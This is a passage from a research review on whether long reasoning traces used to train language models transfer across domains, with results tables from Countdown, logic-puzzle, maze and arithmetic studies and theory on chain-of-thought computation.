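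This procedural knowledge is narrow. A document about slopes helped with slopes, and Ruis and colleagues say that their findings cover only procedures within one mathematical task. They also found that code was heavily overrepresented among the most influential documents for every task, both those that helped and those that hurt, and they ask whether some kinds of data teach a model about several tasks at once. Later work has trained models on such data directly. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on data generated by simple algorithms improves particular algorithmic abilities, depending on the type of data, which also falls short of showing a general procedure that helps everywhere.

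### Useful habits before reinforcement learning

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for a reasoning procedure in the text that models write. They used reinforcement learning to train two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Both models started with low scores, and Qwen rose to about 60 percent and Llama to about 30.

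One of the puzzles in the paper is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. An invented trace might read:

> I could start from 30 and try to make 2 from the other numbers. (25 + 3) / 4 is 7, which is too big. 25 − 3 × 4 is 13, which is worse. That isn't working, so I'll start from the target instead. 32 is 8 × 4, which leaves 8 to make from 25, 30 and 3. 30 − 25 is 5, and 5 + 3 is 8. To check, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32, and every number appears once.

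This short trace contains all four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues counted: setting a subgoal (make 2), verifying each result against what is needed, backtracking when the attempts fail, and then working backward from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen did these things much more often than Llama, especially verifying and backtracking.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown traces in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed the missing behaviours, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen, even when every example trace ended in a wrong answer. With traces of the same length that contained only placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 percent, so practice at writing longer responses was not enough.

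All of this training and testing used Countdown, so the experiment shows that the behaviours help a model learn that game, but not that they carry over to other tasks. In a further run that comes closer to testing transfer, Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that contained the behaviours, had a larger model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. Reinforcement learning on Countdown then worked about as well as it had for Qwen. It worked less well when the pages showed few of the behaviours. This suggests that habits learned from general mathematical text helped the model learn a specific game.

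### From an arithmetic game to science and code

Ren and colleagues did the reverse, training on Countdown and testing on other domains. They used Qwen3-32B to generate long traces for 20,000 Countdown puzzles, then trained several base models on these traces with SFT for eight epochs, or passes through the data. The traces contain many failed attempts, checks and fresh starts, but no science, no programming and no mathematics beyond arithmetic.

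The comparison uses the same base models, trained either on the long mathematics traces described earlier or on those traces with the thinking removed. The shortened traces keep the same 20,000 problems, each with the tidy worked solution and correct answer that followed the thinking. The scores below, in percent, are for Qwen3-14B-Base.

| Benchmark | Start | Countdown traces | Mathematics, thinking removed | Mathematics, full traces |
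|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 91.5 | 82.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME24 | 14.7 | 41.7 | 17.0 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 43.8 | 40.3 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 68.9 |

Training on Countdown, a number game, nearly tripled the AIME24 score, while training on worked solutions to 20,000 mathematics problems barely changed it. Countdown traces produced a little over half the AIME24 gain of full mathematics traces and about a third of their LiveCodeBench gain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the Countdown model's score varied between 36.7 and 41.7 percent in the second half of training, so differences of a few points mean little. But the gap between 41.7 and 17.0 is much too large to dismiss as noise. The starting score on GPQA-Diamond is less certain, because the paper's appendix gives it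 as 41.8.

Training on worked solutions led to better results on MMLU-Pro and IFEval than training on Countdown traces. Recalling facts and following instructions leave less room for trial and error. The small drop on IFEval after Countdown training suggests that the procedure helps little with following instructions.

Removing the thinking also makes the model's answers much shorter. On AIME24, the Countdown model averaged about 9,300 tokens per response, and the model trained on worked solutions averaged about 3,500. On GPQA-Diamond, the averages were 4,000 and 1,700. Extra computation could therefore also explain why the Countdown model did better on these benchmarks, so the comparison can't show whether the cause was a shared reasoning procedure or longer responses.

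The results for smaller Qwen3 models were weaker. With Qwen3-8B-Base, Countdown traces raised the AIME24 score from 12.0 to 26.0 percent, while worked solutions raised it to only 13.3 percent. Outside mathematics, the traces beat worked solutions by only one point on LiveCodeBench and trailed them by 3.5 points on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on MMLU-Pro. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained nothing in mathematics.

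The evidence for transfer is weaker in InternLM2.5-20B, a base model from another family. It has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started with much lower scores. Training on Countdown traces raised its AIME24 score only from 1.7 to 2.3 percent and its MATH500 score from 53.7 to 54.5. The model could learn from long traces, since full mathematics traces raised its AIME24 score to 16.7 and its MATH500 score to 80.3. Countdown training raised its MMLU-Pro score by 13 points, but worked solutions raised it by 14, so that gain probably has little to do with searching or checking.

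Ren and colleagues suggest that Countdown supplies procedures but hardly any mathematical knowledge, so a model can benefit only if it already knows enough mathematics to use them. The InternLM results fit this account, but they also fit the possibility that Qwen3 learned the procedures during pretraining and the Countdown traces only made it use them more often. This is quite plausible, because an earlier Qwen model verified and backtracked before any reinforcement learning.

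In a further run, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 60.3 percent on AIME24 after SFT on 20,000 long programming traces, not far below the 66.0 percent it scored after training on mathematics traces. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 66.9 percent after training on programming traces and 55.1 percent after training on mathematics traces. The subject of the traces therefore matters, particularly for code, but the programming traces still produced most of the gain in mathematics. However, they came from a different teacher, and programming problems often contain a good deal of mathematics.

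### Is Countdown too close to mathematics?

Countdown has little subject matter beyond arithmetic. A model that works through 20,000 puzzles gets a lot of practice at factoring numbers and calculating accurately, both of which help in contest mathematics. The largest gains were in mathematics, as we would expect if this practice explained the improvement. The gains in science don't rule this out, because many GPQA-Diamond questions involve calculation. LiveCodeBench is better evidence that the reasoning procedure carries over, but the gain there was only about 6 points for the 14B model and 4 for the 8B model.

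*D-CoT* (Ubukata, 2026) used training material much further from mathematics. The 5,079 examples come from seven practical fields, including corporate politics, supply chains and the upkeep of old computer systems. For each request, a larger model wrote a good response and a plausible but flawed one, and training made the good response more likely and the flawed one less likely. Tags in the good responses mark where to establish facts, where to explore ideas and where to calculate. The model being trained was the finished version of Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length.

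After training on logistics, the model's GPQA-Diamond score rose from 43.0 to 52.8 percent with the same prompt and sampling settings. Most of what carried over to physics and chemistry seems to have been a tendency to reach a conclusion before running out of space, which is useful but arguably only a small part of a good reasoning procedure. Before training, the scoring program could find no answer in 31 percent of responses, compared with 4 percent afterward. If each missing answer counts as a guess among four options, a correction that Ubukata also reports, the scores become 50.8 and 53.9 percent, and the gain shrinks from 10 points to 3. The average response length also fell, from 5,875 tokens to 2,772.

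### From logic puzzles to olympiad mathematics

Grid puzzles are a middle case because they require long searches but very little arithmetic. Two projects, Logic-RL and Enigmata (both 2025), reported that training on puzzles improved models' performance in mathematics. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) argue in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* that neither settles the question. Enigmata included mathematics problems in its training. Logic-RL used only puzzles but relied mainly on pass@1 and on tests no harder than AIME24, so it could not show whether the model had learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

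Maniparambil and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics. In one of them, Bridges, the solver connects islands so that each has a stated number of bridges. The model had already been trained to follow instructions but had had no reinforcement learning. It solved none of the puzzles at first, so RLVR had almost nothing to reward. The researchers therefore began with SFT on traces from a DeepSeek reasoning model, keeping only those that ended in a correct solution.

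They ran two versions of RLVR from this SFT checkpoint. Both used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that proved more stable with responses of 25,000 tokens or more. One version rewarded only correct and partly correct puzzle solutions, while the other added a bonus for unusual correct solutions. The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, with 32 attempts at each. Scores are in percent.

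| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME25, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 |
| Puzzle SFT | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| SFT, then ordinary RLVR | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| SFT, then RLVR with novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 |

Training on puzzles alone more than doubled the number of olympiad problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), though about 97 percent of its attempts still failed. Researchers dispute whether a rise in pass@32 shows a new ability. That dispute does not affect the result on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the same school contest as AIME24, where puzzle SFT nearly tripled the score for a single attempt. Both versions of RLVR added less than 3 points to that score.

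Maniparambil and colleagues chose their starting model partly because it already knew plenty of mathematics. They wanted any improvement to come from better use of existing knowledge. This is a fair test of whether a procedure can carry over, but the result, like the Countdown result, applies to models that already know the target subject.

### Counting the steps

To find out what had carried over, the researchers counted reasoning primitives, the recurring types of step in a trace. They used nine labels: planning, setting up notation, enumerating cases, hypothesising, computing, checking, backtracking, summarising, and a catch-all for filler and formatting.

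A program cut each trace into spans of roughly 80 to 250 tokens, splitting at paragraph breaks and at words such as "wait", "suppose" and "alternatively". Two DeepSeek models labelled sample spans, and the researchers revised the instructions until the two models' labels matched on 86 percent of them. They then trained a small classifier on 35,000 labelled spans, about half from puzzles and half from mathematics, and used it to label the rest. Its agreement with the DeepSeek labels, averaged over the nine types, was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each span gets only one label, so a quick "no, that fails" in the middle of a calculation probably isn't counted as backtracking.

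These are the average counts per trace on OlymMATH-Hard. A run is an unbroken series of spans labelled as setting up, computing or checking.

| | Start | Puzzle SFT | Ordinary RLVR | RLVR with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Backtracking | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Longest run, in spans | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Pass@32 (percent) | 16 | 23 | 29 | 36 |

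The results of the first stage are what the shared-procedure explanation predicts. Before training, the model hardly ever hypothesised or backtracked on mathematics problems, and it checked its work in about one trace in ten. After SFT on puzzles, it did all three on mathematics problems that looked nothing like the puzzles, and it solved more of them.

Ordinary RLVR then raised the mathematics score again, while hypothesising fell by 70 percent and backtracking by 80 percent. The model computed and checked more, in runs that were twice as long. If mathematics had improved because the model learned to try ideas and abandon bad ones, losing most of that behaviour should have lowered the score. On the puzzles it was training on, hypothesising and backtracking fell by 95 to 98 percent over 20 training steps, while puzzle scores rose.

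Maniparambil and colleagues explain this by the difference between the two tasks. As the model gets better at the training puzzles, its first approach is usually right. Trying alternatives then takes extra effort and seldom changes the result, so reinforcement learning makes it rarer. Carrying a sound approach further also helps in mathematics, which would account for the higher score. But on hard problems the first approach often fails, and a model that has lost the habit of abandoning a failed approach gets stuck.

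On this account, reinforcement learning should preserve backtracking on tasks where it helps. It helps in Countdown because finding a combination that works often requires trying several. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on Countdown after showing it all four behaviours, backtracking and verification did become more common, while setting subgoals and working backward became less common.

The OLMo counts could also have dropped partly because the model commented less on its attempts, as happened in their Qwen run. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it went through candidate solutions without commenting on them. It was still searching, but a classifier that looks for explicit remarks would have recorded less checking. However, a model that was trying many alternatives without comment would probably not write such long runs of computing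 and checking as OLMo did.

The explanation can still fit the RLVR result if the shared procedure includes careful execution and checking as well as recovery from mistakes. Checking did rise, from 4.0 to 5.6 spans per trace. But if more backtracking explains one gain and less backtracking explains the next, the explanation no longer predicts which steps should matter.

### Rewarding unusual solutions

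The novelty bonus was an attempt to keep the lost steps. For each correct attempt, the method measures how surprising the text is to the SFT checkpoint, using the 100 tokens to which that checkpoint assigned the lowest probability. An average over the whole trace would be useless, because almost all of the 25,000 or so tokens are predictable and the averages hardly differ. With s as the surprise score of an attempt, the reward becomes

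R = R₀ + 0.1 × z, where z = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

Here R₀ is the ordinary puzzle reward. The mean and standard deviation are computed only from correct attempts at the same puzzle, and z is limited to between −2 and +2. Wrong attempts get no bonus, however strange they are.

With the bonus, backtracking returned to its level after SFT, hypothesising recovered to about 60 percent of its level, and pass@32 rose from 29 to 36. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that recovery steps help in mathematics, because adding the bonus during training raised both the steps and the score. But the bonus rewards surprising text of any kind, so it may have made the model's attempts more varied in many ways besides backtracking. Variety alone tends to raise pass@32, and pass@1 rose only from 2.8 to 3.2 percent.

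Of the 100 problems, both RLVR models solved 20, only the model with the bonus solved 16, only the ordinary one solved 9, and neither solved 55. The bonus model made 512 attempts at the 16 problems that only it solved, and 24 were correct. A recovery pattern, with hypothesising and backtracking close together, appeared in 3 of the 24 correct attempts and 8 of the 488 wrong ones. The pattern was about eight times as common among the correct attempts, but 21 of the 24 succeeded without it.

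These numbers are also small enough for luck to matter. The 16 problems averaged one or two correct attempts each, so a second set of 32 attempts might well produce a different list. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23 percent of the time. Each run's score comes from its best checkpoint on this benchmark, which favours lucky checkpoints. On HMMT, a collection of 123 contest problems, the bonus model scored 49.6 percent and the SFT model 46.3, a difference of four problems. The rise from 16 to 36 over the whole sequence of training is much harder to attribute to chance than the 7-point gain from the bonus.

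Two of the published traces show the range of behavior that the label "backtracking" can cover. One problem asks for the minimum of an expression in three positive variables. In a typical failure, the ordinary RLVR model found a lower bound of 480, saw that the conditions for reaching it contradict each other, and answered 480 anyway. The bonus model recovered from a mistake in the way the explanation describes. It first assumed that all three variables were equal, which gave 784. It then tested whether that point could be a minimum, found that it couldn't, dropped the assumption and reached the right answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

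The other problem asks for the angle between two lines in a regular tetrahedron. Both models calculated an obtuse angle, but the convention is to give the acute one. The bonus model repeated the calculation in two other coordinate systems and got the same result. It then gave a false value for the angle between two edges and switched to the acute angle. The classifier counted three backtracking steps in this trace, but none of them uncovered a mistake in the original calculation. Maniparambil and colleagues picked both traces because the change of course is easy to see, so they may not be typical.

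### Do these steps cause the gains?

A model may backtrack because it is struggling with a question, so counting backtracking phrases can make a useful step look harmful. Ren and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait" and "try again" in the GPQA-Diamond answers of Qwen3-14B during training on mathematics traces. After one epoch, wrong answers contained about 27 such phrases per thousand tokens and correct answers about 12. By the end of training, the figures were 10 and 9. Phrases that signal checking were more common in correct answers, at 7 against 4 after one epoch. These counts don't establish that backtracking hurts or that checking helps, since harder questions probably cause both more backtracking and more errors.

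Maniparambil and colleagues accept this limit for their own counts, which they describe as a diagnostic tool, not proof of what caused each solution. They also tested only one starting model and one family of reinforcement learning methods.

A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same puzzle traces, but with the backtracking in one copy's traces replaced by other text of equal length, and then compare the two on mathematics. Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder control is similar, but they tested it on Countdown again. In the experiments that do measure transfer, the Countdown and puzzle traces introduced new habits, much longer responses and a stronger teacher's style all at once.

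## Does the content of the trace matter, or only its form and length?

The models trained on Countdown searched and checked their work, but they also wrote thousands more tokens per answer than models trained on tidy solutions. According to the extra computation explanation, those extra tokens could produce the gains regardless of their content. Researchers have tested this by training models on damaged traces, including some taken from a different problem. The results depend on the kind of damage and on how long a calculation the problem needs.

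### Why writing helps a fixed-depth network

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on another's result must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can complete before producing the next token.

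Suppose someone shuffles five cups a thousand times and asks where each cup ended up. A model that has to answer immediately can save layers by combining shuffles in pairs, but a long enough series will still need more layers than it has. If the model writes down the positions after each shuffle, it only has to apply the next shuffle to the positions it just wrote. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes each written token as "a kind of recurrent state", because it carries a result forward into the next step.

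Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a general version of this argument. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. Without those steps, it can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. They also trained small transformers on a task like the cups and on two others that seem to require step-by-step work. Models that had to answer immediately needed many layers or failed, while shallow models that wrote out their steps succeeded.

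The number of steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, or about 10 steps for a question of 1,000 tokens. If the steps grow in proportion to the question's length, the model can track the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Some of these differences rest on widely believed but unproved conjectures. The proofs also concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, and training may not find those weights.

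### Would a row of dots do?

Writing helps with the cups because the tokens contain the positions. A row of dots is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so the text carries no result from one dot to the next. The network can process all the dots at once, which allows more parallel calculation but no additional steps that build on earlier ones. *Think before you speak* (2023), a paper on meaningless "pause" tokens, notes that adding M pauses to an input of K tokens raises the parallel calculations per layer from K to K + M, while the number of layers stays the same. Merrill (2025) proves in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that even a large amount of such padding leaves a transformer limited to a class of highly parallel problems. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also describes pauses as strictly less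 powerful than a chain of thought.

Extra tokens can still be useful without meaningful content, but models have trouble learning to use them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) tested filler tokens on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Filler helped only after training on worked examples whose steps could run in parallel. Models trained on filler alone did no better than models that answered immediately, and models trained on traces in which each step depends on earlier ones couldn't use filler at all. Long reasoning traces are mostly of this second kind, so they are unlikely to help merely by giving a model more tokens over which to compute.

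The theory therefore supports only a limited version of the extra computation explanation. Long traces can let a model do longer calculations if the tokens carry intermediate results. The model has to be able to use those results, but they don't have to form a valid argument or even be readable to a person.

### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged long traces in several ways to see which features a student model needs. The original data were 4,618 mathematics traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, all ending in correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, separately on these traces and on each damaged version. The wrong-answer version used an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers. The average covers MATH500, AIME24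 and two other sets of competition problems, and scores are in percent.

| Training traces | Average | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 | 16.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
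| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 | 10.0 |

Shuffling all the steps removed most or all of the benefit of training. The exact share depends on the starting model's average, which the paper's table gives as 56.7, although the model's four scores average 54.2, a figure that also appears elsewhere in the paper.

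Training on traces with wrong final answers did little harm. The average score fell by 3.2 points, and 2.5 of those came from AIME24, where the drop from 40 to 30 percent is a difference of three problems out of 30. The loss from shuffling steps is harder to attribute to chance because it grew as more steps were shuffled. The average was 62.3 with a third of the steps shuffled and 57.2 with two thirds.

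The models trained on shuffled steps wrote longer responses than the model trained on correct traces and used more phrases such as "wait". Over 92 percent of their responses opened with such a phrase, before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on steps from other problems would write a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The model trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted wrote nine times as many tokens as the starting model, but its average score was 53.5.

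The random-digit result can be explained without assuming that a model can reason with nonsense numbers. When 70 percent of the digits are random, the original digit still appears 37 percent of the time (30 percent untouched and 7 percent by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7 percent of the time. A student can learn that the original digit is the most likely one and then write correct arithmetic in its own traces. When every digit is random, the student can no longer learn which digit is correct, which would explain the sudden collapse to 2.7 percent. If so, students tolerate noisy examples but may still need correct numbers when they solve a problem themselves.

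Wrong final answers also do only mild damage, because a long trace can contain many sound steps and one fatal mistake. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 collected traces gave 50.0 percent on AIME25, while training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3 percent. This doesn't show that errors help, because the larger set had more than twice as many examples, and keeping only correct answers had removed many of the long attempts at hard problems. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong answers could train a model better than correct solutions written by people. It attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the model being trained would have written.

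Errors in the steps and errors in the answer may have different effects. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) tests the two separately by pairing wrong traces with right answers and right traces with wrong answers. It also varies whether the mistake is in the first or the last equation. As the title indicates, later reinforcement learning can undo what a model learned from corrupted traces.

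Li, Cao and colleagues tested the models trained on damaged traces only on mathematics, which was also the subject of the traces. Their results show which features of a trace help a model learn mathematics, but they are only indirect evidence about transfer, since different features could help in science or code.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Replacing the steps with ones from other problems made the 32-billion-parameter model perform worse than it had before training. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) made a similar swap and got very different results. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The correct traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the squares with the lowest total of distance already travelled and estimated distance left. For the swapped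 version, they paired each maze and its correct path with the log from a different maze.

The training mazes had no loops. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved for new mazes of the same type, loop-free mazes with longer corridors, and open caves that can contain loops. The lower half of the table comes from a follow-up experiment in which they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 mazes, a tenth as many as in the first experiment, with the logs written in English.

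| Model | Training traces | Same type | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | None, path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Small model | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None, path only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The small models trained on logs about the wrong maze did as well as those trained on correct logs, and both did far better than those trained without logs. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models on another type of maze with loops, those trained on logs about the wrong maze solved 89.1 percent of new mazes of that type, compared with 56.2 percent for those trained on correct logs. When they repeated the training from different random starting weights, the figures were 86.8 and 64.9 percent.

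A swapped log contains no information about the maze being solved, so it can't store intermediate results. It could still teach a new model how the grid works, such as which coordinates are adjacent. A pretrained model would need this less, and in Qwen3-8B-Base the advantage of swapped logs over no logs disappeared. Correct logs raised its score on long corridors by 21 points. Valmeekam and colleagues consider the Qwen results broadly in line with their main finding, because the model trained on swapped logs still scored far higher than the untrained model. But for transfer in pretrained language models, the more relevant comparison is with training without logs. That scored higher than training on swapped logs, by about 2 points on the two loop-free types of maze and by 23 points on caves.

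*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) draws on the maze results to argue that people should not treat traces as a record of a model's thinking. The paper limits this claim to what a reader can learn from a trace and leaves open how the tokens help the model. A trace might mislead a reader and still contain numbers that the model needs.

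### When the calculation gets longer

Puduppully and colleagues, whose co-authors include Kambhampati and another of the maze researchers, repeated the swap on arithmetic problems of varying length. They trained 12-layer transformers with 124 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that a program can check step by step. One of the problems, reworded and without an irrelevant sentence about walruses, reads:

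> Each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut). A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. Counting only these organs, how many organs are there in the salt marsh?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The solution runs as follows:

- The marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees.
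- Each manatee has 21 salivary glands.
- Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16.
- The marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14.

The final multiplication depends on the 16, which depends on the 21, which depends on the 18. A model that has already written 21 and 16 has only one multiplication left. If the trace comes from another problem, its numbers don't help, and the model has to compute the whole chain within its 12 layers.

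The benchmark counts this as five operations, including reading the 18 from the question. A model can solve a problem that short without a usable trace. Puduppully and colleagues found that a model trained on swapped traces solved 96.5 percent of problems with five operations, but only 36.6 percent of those with ten. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on problems of up to 15 operations.

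| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None, answer only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

In the first column, the swapped model scored 81.7 percent, lower than the 87.6 percent for a model that wrote no trace. Both scores are high because most problems in that column are short, and small transformers can solve those without writing anything down. At 20 operations, both models scored close to the roughly 15 percent that a program would get by always answering zero, while the model trained on correct traces scored 83.3 percent. Unlike in the maze study, the swapped traces did not help at all.

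Scrambling the first 10 percent of sentences did no measurable harm. This destroyed the order of about 21 percent of the tokens, because the scrambling always continued to the end of a sentence. The first sentence of a correct trace can only state a value given in the question, since the model hasn't calculated anything yet. In the manatee problem that value is 18, which the model can reread in the question. Scrambling 30 percent of the sentences also breaks up calculated values such as 21, and the harm grows with the length of the problem.

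None of the traces from the models trained on scrambled sentences passed the checking program, so a trace can be useful without being valid. Even the model trained only on correct traces gave an invalid trace with 31.6 percent of its right answers on problems with 23 operations. Some of these traces used the wrong quantity but the right value. In the manatee problem, for example, adding the number of manatees to the number of ilea would be invalid, because the sum should use the number of salivary glands. The total would still be 39, because the wrong quantity and the right one are both 21. In other cases, a later step multiplied a wrong value by zero, so the error didn't affect the answer.

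Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the conflict with the maze study arises because the unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, whereas the harder arithmetic problems required longer calculations. The form of the answer may also matter, because writing out a long path through a maze gives the model more rounds of calculation than writing the single number that answers an arithmetic problem.

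These models are very small, and two runs with the same recipe differed by about ten points at 23 operations. That is too much noise to rank correct traces against lightly scrambled ones, but too little to explain the 67-point gap between correct and swapped traces at 20 operations.

### Length, difficulty and branching

Long traces usually come from hard problems, so an apparent benefit of length could be a benefit of difficulty. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* by joining pairs of easy, unrelated problems into single questions. They compared these with single hard problems whose traces were of similar length. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 33.3 percent on AIME24 after training on either set.

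They then held difficulty constant and trained the same model on sets of 300 traces of different lengths. As trace length rose from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens, accuracy increased from 87.6 to almost 93 percent on MATH500 and from 56.9 to over 63 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. This is one of the few experiments on length that include a test outside mathematics. However, the longest traces also gave the model eight times as much text to learn from as the shortest, and every trace contained reasoning about its own question. The results support using longer meaningful traces, but the experiment didn't test length without content.

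Models can also learn less from longer traces. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, and kept only traces with correct answers. DeepSeek's traces were longer on average, but all four base models learned more from gpt-oss's. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 76.3 percent when trained on gpt-oss traces and 71.5 percent when trained on DeepSeek's. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5 and 29.5 percent. Allowing longer answers at test time did not close the gap.

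The two teachers' traces were organised differently. Another model labelled the steps and classified 33 percent of DeepSeek's steps as proposing a new approach, compared with 23 percent of gpt-oss's. After such a step, DeepSeek proposed another new approach 53 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for gpt-oss. DeepSeek's traces often abandoned an idea before working out where it led, and students trained on them learned to do the same.

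Li, Xi and colleagues tested whether this branching was the cause by removing the DeepSeek traces with the largest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". They then retrained the students for the same number of training steps. As controls, they removed the traces with the least branching and, separately, the longest traces. The table gives the average over the five benchmarks, in percent.

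| DeepSeek traces used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4 | 49.5 |
| Without the 20% that branch most | 59.4 | 51.2 |
| Without the 20% that branch least | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| Without the longest 20% | 54.5 | 44.4 |

Removing heavily branching traces improved results, while removing long ones made them worse. With a higher limit on answer length, the largest gain from removing branching traces was 3.6 points. These gains are small compared with the gap between the teachers for Llama, and filtering may also have changed which problems remained in the training set. All five benchmarks tested mathematics, so "generalization" in the paper's title means performance on new mathematics problems.

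An alternative is useful only if the model follows it far enough to find out whether it works, so the branching result need not conflict with the idea that models benefit from learning to try alternatives. This also fits the earlier experiment, in which removing sentences with words such as "wait" hurt performance little, while shuffling the steps hurt it a great deal. A student model can do without the phrases that mark a change of approach, as long as the steps still build on one another.

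Trained models sometimes write more even when a problem doesn't need more work. In the maze study, the rank correlation between the length of the small model's traces and the length of the A* search was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on unfamiliar ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave the model 100 grids with no walls, it solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) reviews conflicting findings on length and concludes that neither the presence of reasoning nor its length is enough to predict how useful training data will be.

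### What this leaves of the extra computation explanation

A trace often doesn't need to be correct at every step, but length alone is not enough for problems that need long calculations. Training on long traces plausibly teaches a model to write down results that it can use later. This habit could carry over from mathematics to any domain where answers depend on many earlier steps, but it should help much less with questions that mainly test recall.

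The Countdown results fit this prediction, since the gains were much larger on AIME24 than on MMLU-Pro. But we would expect much the same pattern if the models had learned a shared reasoning procedure. A better test would be to train separate models on mathematics traces with intact, shuffled or swapped steps, all of the same length, and compare the models on science and code. If shuffling and swapping removed the gains there too, transfer would have to depend on more than the number of tokens.

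## Does training release abilities the base model already had?

A long trace can help only if the model can carry out the steps it writes down. According to the elicitation explanation, base models can already do this. They learned to plan, calculate, check and backtrack from worked solutions and arguments in their pretraining data, and later training mainly teaches them when to do each. A model that learns this from mathematics problems can improve at chemistry without new skills, provided it already knows enough chemistry. Transfer should then be strongest in subjects that were common in pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspected this pattern in their six-domain comparison.

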